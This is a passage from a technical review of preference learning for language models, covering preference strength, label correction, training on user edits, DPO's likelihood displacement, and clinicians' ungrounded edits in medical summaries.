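Annotator agreement gave a clear gain of 3 points. To measure agreement, the researchers scored a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, made the scores for opposing preferences negative, and averaged over the four annotators. The signal is therefore partly an average of four strength ratings. It could also help by reducing the influence of mistaken labels, which tend to occur where annotators disagree.

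Inferring preference strength from annotator agreement requires many more labels unless a developer already has several per pair. ResponseRank matched the plain loss on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, but four labels on each of the remaining 70% add up to 2.8 times as many labels as one on every pair. A fairer test would give the plain loss the same number of labels, spread over more pairs.

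The ranking loss also contributed to the gain, because using the same agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss added only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the ranking loss performed worse than the plain loss. Rankings of two preferences tolerated noise better than longer ones, but gained less from accurate scores.

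Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language-model policy with these reward models, but they trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, using true rewards to order the preferences. Results were often better than with the plain loss, but each setting had only five runs and most differences were within the margin of error.

### What response times could add

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why response time might still be worth recording. Both use the drift–diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. In the version used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap $\Delta$, and the person chooses A at ½ or B at −½. The average final evidence is then $P(A) - ½$. It also equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time,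 so

$$\Delta = \frac{P(A) - \tfrac12}{\text{average response time}}.$$

In practice, choice frequencies can't distinguish a gap of 50 from a gap of 100, but the average response times would be 0.01 for the first and 0.005 for the second, in the model's units. The paper proves that a reward model given only a new annotator's binary choices can't always adapt to that person's preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

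The formula works at any level of noise, so it would handle noise that varies between prompts, but it requires a fixed evidence threshold. If an annotator is more careful on medical prompts and needs twice as much evidence before choosing, the estimated gap falls by half. Differences in caution would distort the scale just as differences in noise distort choice frequencies, and time spent reading would distort it further.

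*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the model to anonymous annotators with different preferences. If half of them have a gap of 4 in favour of A and the other half a gap of 1 in favour of B, the average gap is 1.5 in favour of A. But only 63% of choices would favour A, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those choices would give a gap of only 0.5. The paper gives a method for recovering the true average from response times, assuming that all annotators have the same threshold. It recommends logging response times in future datasets, because standard preference datasets don't yet include them and logging them takes little extra work.

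MultiPref suggests that the total time spent on a task isn't enough to infer preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues expect a stronger signal from simpler tasks in which people make a single choice without adding ratings or explanations.

### Strength inferred from binary labels

A developer who has only binary labels can estimate preference strength by training a reward model and measuring the gap between its scores for the two responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this method. It trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and took the average of the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score as the strength of each preference. For about 25% of the training pairs this average was negative, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher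 even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

The researchers treated these labels as probable mistakes and used GPT-4's choices on a validation set as a check. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the bottom 20% of pairs did worse than chance, while training on the same pairs with flipped labels produced a useful one. Sincere minority views would produce the same result, because the researchers had selected pairs whose labels contradicted the rest of the data. GPT-4 may also share the majority's preferences.

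They then tried several corrections, including flipping the suspect labels and softening them, either of which could include the estimated strength as a margin. Reinforcement learning was much steadier with reward models trained on flipped or softened labels. Adding margins without correcting the labels left it about as unstable as before, so the added stability seems to come from correcting the labels. In evaluations by GPT-4, the resulting policies handled harmful prompts better, with smaller improvements on ordinary requests.

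*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, converts the estimated strength directly into a soft label. A strongly negative estimate gives a target near zero, which trains the new model towards the opposite preference.

These methods are circular as a source of strength, because the estimates come from the binary labels they are meant to improve. Take again the misspelt responses that annotators reject 90% of the time, for which reward models learn a gap of about 2.2. Suppose the developer then trains a new model on the same labels, with one of three corrections:

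| Use of the estimated gap | New gap | Predicted preference for correct spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 2.2 | 90% |
| Margin | 4.4 | 99% |
| Flip the labels that conflict with it | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The soft label reproduces what the first models had learned. The margin doubles the gap, and flipping removes the dissenting 10%, both without any new human judgements. Either change could help if the dissenting labels were careless mistakes. None of the three methods would distinguish the misspelling from a dangerous dose that annotators rejected equally often.

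## Learning from edits: theory and simulated users

People who use an AI writing assistant often correct its drafts before sending them. They do this for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't have to pay for the corrections. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analysed three ways to train on such corrections and tested some of them with simulated users.

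### Three signals in one edit

Suppose an assistant drafts a 100-word email and the user replaces ten of the words. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the draft and $y'$ for the edited email. The simplest method trains the policy to imitate the edited email by minimising

$$-\log \pi(y' \mid x).$$

This makes all 100 words more likely, including the 90 that the model wrote itself. A second method treats the edited email as preferred to the draft and applies the DPO loss:

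$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The third method uses the edit cost $c$. Misra and colleagues count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version, and divide by the length of the draft. Here the cost is 10/100, or 0.1. A cost model $f$ learns to predict this number by squared error, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose drafts need little editing:

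$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The methods differ most when the user sends the draft unchanged. Imitation makes the draft more likely, and the cost model learns that the draft needed no edits. DPO learns nothing because the two texts are identical, so the gap between them is always zero.

Because edit cost also measures preference strength, a developer could use it as a margin or a weight in DPO. Unlike choice frequencies, it has the same unit on every prompt, but that unit reflects the effort of editing, not the importance of the change. Correcting a dose from 2 mg to 8 mg in a 100-word email has an edit cost of 0.01, while rewriting a 40-word paragraph in a friendlier tone has an edit cost of 0.4. A loss scaled by edit cost would give the change of tone 40 times the weight of the corrected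 dose. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Feedback* that researchers in medicine have used edit distances as coarse proxies for clinically meaningful changes.

The edit cost also depends on how thorough the user is. For the same draft, a user who fixes two of five faults produces a lower cost than one who fixes all five.

### How users edit, in theory

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of the user. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the best policy, which balances a low average edit cost against staying close to the starting model. They assume that

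$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}.$$

One assumption is that if the best policy writes $y'$ four times as often as $y$, users are four times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$. Another is that a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best response.

A simple case meets both assumptions. Suppose there are ten possible emails, the starting model writes each equally often, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Whatever the draft, the user gets the best email 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. The best policy must then write the best email 11 times as often as any other, which happens for only one value of $\beta$. In this theory, $\beta$ describes the user, so the developer can't choose it freely.

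The first assumption leads to Bradley–Terry preferences in two steps. An edit pair containing $y$ and $y'$ can arise in two ways: either the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. The odds that $y'$ is the edited version are the product of two ratios. One compares how often the model writes $y$ and $y'$, and the other compares how often users make the change in each direction. The assumption gives the second ratio, so the odds are

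$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}.$$

The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, where $c(x,y)$ is the average cost of editing $y$. Substituting this cancels the starting model's probabilities and leaves

$$P(y'\succ y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

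This is the Bradley–Terry model with lower edit cost as the reward. If two emails have average edit costs of 0.3 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the email with the lower cost is the edited version in 88% of the pairs that contain both. The paper's formula omits the division by $\beta$, which is correct only when $\beta$ is 1. The error matters for training because, with the division included, DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 would push toward changes in log-probability ten times as large as the best policy needs.

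The assumption requires users to make every edit in both directions, at least occasionally. A user who always deletes "Great question!" and never adds it violates this assumption, just as an annotator who never makes mistakes violates the Bradley–Terry model.

### When each method should win

A model trained to imitate users' edits learns to write what users produce, including any faults they leave in. Misra and colleagues prove that editing reduces the distance between the model's output and the best policy to at most $1-\gamma$ times its original value. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the distance starts at 0.8, users with a $\gamma$ of 0.75 reduce it to 0.2 or less. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the proof guarantees only a distance of 0.72 or less, and collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't lower that bound.

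A developer can keep reducing the guaranteed distance by training on the edits, deploying the new model, and collecting edits of its better drafts. Each round multiplies the guaranteed distance by $1-\gamma$, apart from the error of learning from a limited sample. With a $\gamma$ of 0.1, it would take 22 rounds to cut the distance to a tenth.

For DPO, the edited version has to be better than the draft but doesn't have to be good. DPO's remaining error can therefore shrink to zero even if users fix only part of each draft. However, the edit pairs have to cover the kinds of response that other policies might write. The number of edits that is enough to guarantee a good policy also rises steeply with the largest reward gap the policy can reach. Under the paper's bound, raising that gap from 2 to 5 multiplies the number of edits by about 250.

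Learning from cost requires a starting model that sometimes writes good responses, because costs are recorded only for that model's drafts. The cost model could wrongly predict a low cost for unfamiliar text, so the theory uses the highest cost that fits the data.

| Method | Main limit | When it should do well |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Edited text may still have faults | Users fix everything, or the model starts close to the best policy |
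| DPO | Pairs must cover many kinds of response | Users fix only part of each draft |
| Edit cost | The starting model must sometimes write good responses | A simple rule predicts the cost |

These results are upper bounds on the data each method needs, so they can't prove that a rival method would need more.

### The experiment with strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO but left out learning from cost, which was hard to implement. They adapted two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In one, an assistant summarises articles, and in the other it writes emails based on them. Each kind of article has a list of style preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", but the assistant sees neither the list nor the kind of article.

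Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B played the user. A strong user edited each draft to fit every preference on the list, while a weak user used only some of the preferences, chosen at random. Each kind of user supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. In the test, each policy wrote 200 drafts for a strong user, even if its training data came from a weak user. The table gives the mean edit cost over three runs.

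| Method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a policy during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory well. On summaries, it cut the edit cost by 43% with strong-user data and by almost nothing with weak-user data. DPO did better than imitation on both sets of weak-user data, but on summaries the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. That lead disappeared when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for imitation). DPO also beat imitation on emails with strong-user data, where imitation should have done best.

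DPO on summaries from strong users gave the worst result, and its summaries needed more editing than the untrained model's. A mean edit cost above 1 means that some edited summaries were longer than the drafts, because a rewrite that adds no length has an edit cost of at most 1.

Policies trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat the same text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With every method, the researchers cut off a response once it started to repeat 200 consecutive characters. The costs in the table are for these trimmed drafts, so a developer would need a similar filter to reproduce them. The researchers chose the training settings that made 200 held-out edited texts most probable. That is the goal of imitation and may be a poor guide to which DPO policy writes best, so this choice may have added to DPO's problems.

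The model trained with the combined losses wrote by far the best summaries, but on emails with weak-user data it did no better than the untrained model. It sometimes failed by applying the wrong style. For one article it used questions and answers when the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and for another it wrote ordinary prose when the user wanted questions and answers.

Since no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also tried choosing among the three trained policies during use. The system tries each policy once, then picks the one with the lowest value of

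$$\bar{c}_i-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{c}_i$ is the policy's average edit cost so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has used it, and $t$ is the number of the current round. The second term gives rarely used policies another chance. On summaries, the system moved towards the best policy. On emails with strong-user data, its cost was about as high as that of the worst of the three, although this varied a lot between runs. The researchers emphasise that it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, but the figures were 0.159 for this system and 0.161 for the combined loss, which is no real difference. Its practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance how thorough the users will be.

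Every preference in the experiment concerned style, so the results don't show what would happen if the most important edits were small factual corrections.

### Why DPO can make the preferred text less likely

Edit pairs pose a particular problem for DPO because the two texts share most of their words. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so it can fall while the edited version becomes less likely, as long as the draft becomes less likely still. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly raise the log-probability of the preferred and rejected text. One step of DPO changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

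$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The more alike the texts are, the larger $g_w\cdot g_l$ tends to be. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2=10$, $\|g_l\|^2=14$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=11$, the changes are −1 and −3, so both texts become less likely even though the gap between them widens by 2.

A one-word edit shows where the loss of probability occurs. Suppose a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon in the main hall." The words before the change have the same context in both versions, so DPO's upward and downward effects on their probability cancel. "Thursday" becomes more likely. The words after the change have slightly different contexts, and DPO raises their probability after "Thursday" and lowers it after "Tuesday". Yuan and colleagues assume that the model already gave these words at least as high a probability after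 "Thursday" as after "Tuesday". Training affects an unlikely word more than a likely one, so the downward effect is stronger and carries over to the preferred sentence. These losses add up, so a longer shared ending makes the whole sentence less likely.

Their proof covers one training step in a simplified model, but they saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the correct label rose when the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

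A fall in the preferred text's probability is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement and show that it can also be very harmful. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Over ten runs, the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

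The same thing happened with safety training. Using DPO to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training made refusals less likely.

It is less clear that small edits are the cause. Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by several measures of similarity and trained on each group separately. A score based on the model's internal representation of the two texts predicted which groups would lose probability, while edit distance did not. But AI models wrote the UltraFeedback responses independently of one another, so the dataset may contain few pairs as close as a draft and its correction.

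One remedy is to add an imitation term, as Misra and colleagues did in their combined loss. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes a similar combination for machine translation. The imitation term directly trains the model to give the edited text a high probability, which may explain the good results on summaries. But closeness between the texts can't fully explain DPO's failure on summaries, because DPO did better with weak users, who make smaller edits by design, than with strong users.

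Another remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the starting model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. According to *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), this method outperforms ordinary DPO, especially when the two responses differ by only a few edits. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the method shares DPO's basic weakness, because the policy can offset the penalty by making the rejected text even less likely. The loss can therefore fall without the preferred text's likelihood recovering.

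In the refusal experiment, an imitation term stopped the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals more. A filter like this could discard most of the data if applied to edits. Yuan and colleagues outline a different approach that masks some tokens out of the loss. This might suit edits, because a simple comparison of the two versions shows which words the user changed.

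### The case for small differences

Close pairs also have an advantage, because a pair that differs only where one answer is better shows the model what to improve. When two answers differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy, DPO can widen the gap through any of these differences, including irrelevant ones.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama 3 8B's answers to 32,000 prompts while changing as little as possible. For comparison, they paired Llama's answers with new ones from a stronger model, and also had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two Llama answers. They then trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with a loss called APO-zero,

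$$-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The first term pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the second pushes the rejected answer's down, so the loss no longer depends only on the gap. The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints.

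| Preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| New answer from a stronger model | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +4.65 |

Training on revised answers improved the model more than training on new ones with both losses, even though a stronger model had improved on Llama's answer in each case. This supports the argument for close pairs. With DPO, however, the revisions helped less than a choice between two of Llama's own answers, so their benefit depended on the loss. The difference between losses also varied with the version of the benchmark. On a later version, the revisions added 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero.

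The revisions also changed much of the vocabulary. On average, a revised answer and its original shared 43% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers. A ten-word correction to a 100-word email would leave much more vocabulary in common, so this experiment doesn't show how APO-zero handles typical edits.

*DCRM* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training works best on pairs of texts in which useful differences make up a large share of all the differences. It estimates that share by comparing the difference in reward with the edit distance and the difference in the texts' probabilities under the starting model. A one-word correction to a dose would score highly because it raises the reward a lot while changing little text. Using edit distance as preference strength would instead give that correction almost no weight.

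### PRELUDE and CIPHER

An assistant can also learn from edits without training the underlying model. Gao and colleagues proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which the assistant infers a written description of what the user wants and adds it to later prompts. They chose this approach because training a separate model for each user is expensive and might invalidate the developer's safety testing from before release. Another reason was that users can read and correct the description.

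Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one, usually five.
2. A language model merges the preferences recorded for those requests into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft that follows the description, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER records the same description for this request. Otherwise, a language model writes a new one that explains the edit.

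Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user first checked whether a draft met the hidden preferences and edited it only if it didn't, because without this check GPT-4 changed every draft. The table gives the average number of tokens edited per draft over 200 rounds.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 165 | 42 |
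| Assistant given the hidden preferences | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Most of the remaining edits to summaries were needed because CIPHER failed to infer the right preferences, since an assistant that knew them needed a fifth as much editing. CIPHER's description of the user's preferences was closer to the correct list than to any other for 48% of summaries, compared with 20% for a random guess.

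Matching preferences to the kind of article was essential. Two simpler methods that learned one description of the user's preferences for all articles increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35% compared with no learning. Showing the assistant past edits without describing them reduced editing by about 20%.

CIPHER started without any data and improved within 200 rounds, while Misra and colleagues trained their summary policies on 20,000 edits. Someone who edited ten summaries a day would take more than five years to make that many edits. Fine-tuning therefore seems better suited to preferences that many users share, while written descriptions seem better suited to one person's preferences.

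A small test with people suggests caution about both sets of results. Three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries from CIPHER and from the assistant that knew the hidden preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and their edits to the rest totaled a distance of 211. Even if only ten of the summaries came from CIPHER, that is about 21 per summary, compared with 165 for the GPT-4 user. Jeong and colleagues also point out that the simulated edits weren't based on how real users edit. Gao and colleagues gave the three people the list of preferences and asked them to make the summaries fit it, so these people weren't editing for their own purposes either.

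## Training on edits made by people

The three people in Gao and colleagues' small test edited towards preferences that the researchers chose, as simulated users do. Misra and colleagues left a test with people for future work. In practice, paid annotators edit to follow a developer's instructions, while users edit because they need the text. Users also often have information that the model lacks, which makes their edits harder to learn from.

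### Edits by paid annotators

For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to compare two responses and then improve the one they preferred, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked edited, chosen, then rejected. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings, using a loss without the margin from Llama 2. Three ranked responses give three pairs instead of one, and the extra pairs take only the time spent editing because the annotator has already read the text.

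The ranking is correct only if every edit improves the response. Meta considered the edited responses worth collecting, but it didn't publish a comparison of reward models trained with and without them, which would show how much they helped.

When Meta added image understanding, it let annotators correct inaccuracies in the chosen response but didn't require them to. Corrections were useful because image tasks require factual accuracy, but editing every response would have reduced the number of labels. Meta also used a language model to create closely matched pairs with less human work. The model inserted small errors, such as a wrong object or a calculation mistake, into existing training conversations, and the altered copies served as the rejected responses.

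In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write feedback on responses and another group edit the responses. For each response, three to five people in the first group each wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful it was and why. The researchers gave the three pieces of feedback that agreed most to someone in the second group, who edited the response. They selected only responses of middling quality for editing, because a perfect response needs no edit and a useless one needs rewriting from scratch. The training set has 14,461 edited responses and is separate from the comparisons with strength ratings that Wang and colleagues released as *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

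Many early editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought was wrong. Their edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that editors preferred cutting because deleting text is easier than writing it. Annotators later reworked these tasks, which gave the researchers a good and a bad edit of the same response.

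They then trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write feedback and another to edit responses using that feedback. The edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. People leave most of a draft alone when they edit, so a model that imitates them can get most words right by copying. The researchers removed this behaviour with reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry method on pairs in which a good edit was ranked above either a bad edit or an unchanged copy.

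### Using edits when the model answers

Wang and colleagues mainly used the two models to improve a chat model's answers as it produced them. The chat model writes a draft, the feedback model supplies up to three pieces of criticism, and the edit model writes the final answer. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4% to 74.8%. A stronger chat model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, gained less. The researchers used this model to test which parts of the system mattered.

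| Treatment of Nemotron's draft | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained feedback model and trained edit model | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Nemotron writes its own feedback and edit | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback model, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |

The Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so even the 2-point gain from the full system could be chance. On AlpacaEval 2, which has easier prompts, Nemotron did at least as well by criticising and editing its own drafts, without training on human edits.

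The advantage was clearer with more computation. With eight drafts, 16 useful pieces of feedback on each, and a reward model to choose among the results, the system scored 91.0% on Arena Hard. Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts took about as much computation and scored 88.5%. Choosing with a newer model raised the system's score to 92.7%. Annotators compared the system's answers with Nemotron's ordinary ones on 44 prompts and found the system better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

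These gains don't show that edits produce a better reward model for chat or better fine-tuning data, because the chat model never changes. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing edits as fine-tuning data when they trained chat models on about 22,000 answers from the full system. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4% to 88.8%. But the system's drafts came from Nemotron, which already scored 85.0%, so most of the improvement could come from imitating a stronger model.

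Nemotron's score rose from 85.0% to 88.4% after it trained on improved versions of its own answers. That is a fairer test, but the gain may come from the reward model choosing among several candidates, which by itself had raised Nemotron's score to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 unedited answers would have shown whether the edits added anything.

### Learning from the words that changed

The edit model's copying reflects a general difficulty with edits: the unchanged words outnumber the changed ones. Two earlier papers, both from 2023, tried to solve this by treating the changed words differently in the loss.

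Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worked on models that describe images and often mention things that aren't there, an error known as hallucination. Annotators corrected the wrong segments in about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. The annotators and the model saw the same image, so the model could in principle have got every corrected detail right. The researchers trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that replaces a response's log-probability with a weighted average:

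$$\frac{1}{|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|}\left[\sum_{t\in y_u}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in y_c}\log p_t\right]$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged words, $y_c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $p_t$ is the probability of word $t$ given the words before it. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If a correction changes 4 words out of 64, those words get 25% of the total weight instead of 6%.

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% cut in hallucinations, covers only invented objects. Counting all types, the share of responses with a hallucination fell by about 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of this improvement didn't need the corrections, because training on ordinary questions about images lowered the share to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrected words also made little difference, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs left hallucinations in 57.5% of responses, three more out of the 146 tested. Ordinary DPO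 therefore worked well on these closely matched pairs, even though such pairs can cause problems.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used edits that doctors and scribes, who write up notes for doctors, made to AI summaries of conversations with patients. They made the edits while using a product in their normal work, and the researchers gave them no editing instructions. On average, the edits changed about 6% of the text.

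Their method lines up the draft with the edited version and sorts the words into those that the user kept, added or removed. For each word with probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\log p \;\text{ if the user kept or added it},\qquad -\log(1-p) \;\text{ if the user removed it}.$$

Suppose a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely, and makes both the new words and the unchanged words, "patient" and "aspirin", more likely. Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't lower the probability of words the user kept from the draft.

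The method slightly outperformed plain imitation of the edited notes. It scored 58.4 out of 100 for word overlap with users' edited notes, compared with 57.8 for imitation. In a separate test with GPT-2, the method scored 39.4, imitation 38.1 and DPO at most 37.9. The models were small, and the training edits came from only 70 notes by seven doctors. Word overlap may also favour a method that reinforces the draft's wording, because the edited notes used for scoring still contained most of the draft.

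Training on so few edits also made the models worse at the notes they had trained on earlier. Overlap with those reference notes fell from 36.1 to 34.3 with plain imitation, but recovered to 36.3 when Yao and colleagues mixed in older examples and applied their method to both sets.

### Additions that the model could not have known

Yao and colleagues treat every edit as something the model should have written. Jeong and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it often fails in medicine. A doctor may add a recent test result, or something a patient said when the recording was off. The addition may well be correct, but nothing in the model's input supports it. Jeong and colleagues call an edit grounded if the input supports it and ungrounded if it doesn't. A model trained to reproduce ungrounded additions can only learn to invent plausible ones.

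To estimate how common ungrounded edits are, the researchers used notes from 30,000 patient visits between 2023 and 2026, which a commercial AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. An AI tagger flagged ungrounded edits in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes by hand and found that 80% of the flags were right, which gives an estimate that $0.57 \times 0.80$, or 45.6%, of the notes contain ungrounded edits.

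The paper reports this as "over 45%", but a check of 20 notes is too small for that much precision. If the reviewer confirmed 16 of 20, the tagger's true rate of correct flags could reasonably be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the share of training notes with an ungrounded edit could be from 33% to 52%. The share could also be higher, because the calculation omits ungrounded edits in notes the tagger didn't flag.

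No public set of clinicians' edits existed, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly simulated one for their training experiments.

| Data | Real or simulated | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 edited notes from a product | Real notes and real edits | Estimating how common ungrounded edits are, and designing the simulation |
| Patient records from MIMIC-III, a public hospital dataset | Real | Input to the models |
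| Clinicians' summaries of the same hospital stays | Real | Content for the simulated edits, and a standard for testing |
| Drafts of those summaries | Written by three open-weight AI models | Starting point for the edits |
| Edits to the drafts | Simulated by GPT-5.5 | Training |

GPT-5.5 first changed the facts in each draft to match the clinician's summary, then changed the layout and style. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable. However, GPT-5.5 edited much more heavily than the users Yao and colleagues studied, though the tasks differ. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models, the edits increased the average draft length from 107 words to 305. If clinicians edit more lightly than GPT-5.5 did, the experiment exaggerates the harm that their edits would do.

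### Training with and without ungrounded edits

The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts, then repeated the training after undoing some or all of the edits that the tagger had marked as ungrounded. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The second column shows how well the medical terms in its summaries match those in the clinicians' summaries, from 0 to 1. The third shows the share of its claims that the patient's records support, and the last shows its accuracy rating from 1 to 5.

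| Training data | Match with clinicians | Supported claims (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90.0 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75.3 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.38 | 78.3 | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.37 | 81.1 | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.38 | 82.8 | 2.72 |
| All undone | 0.37 | 88.0 | 3.32 |

Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but much less accurate. The other two models showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B. A developer who measured only similarity to the clinicians' summaries would have concluded that all three models had improved.

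Undoing the ungrounded edits removed most of the harm to Qwen and kept nearly all of the gain in matching the clinicians' summaries. The gain held partly because the researchers had removed unsupported details from those summaries before scoring, so a model couldn't lose points for omitting those details.

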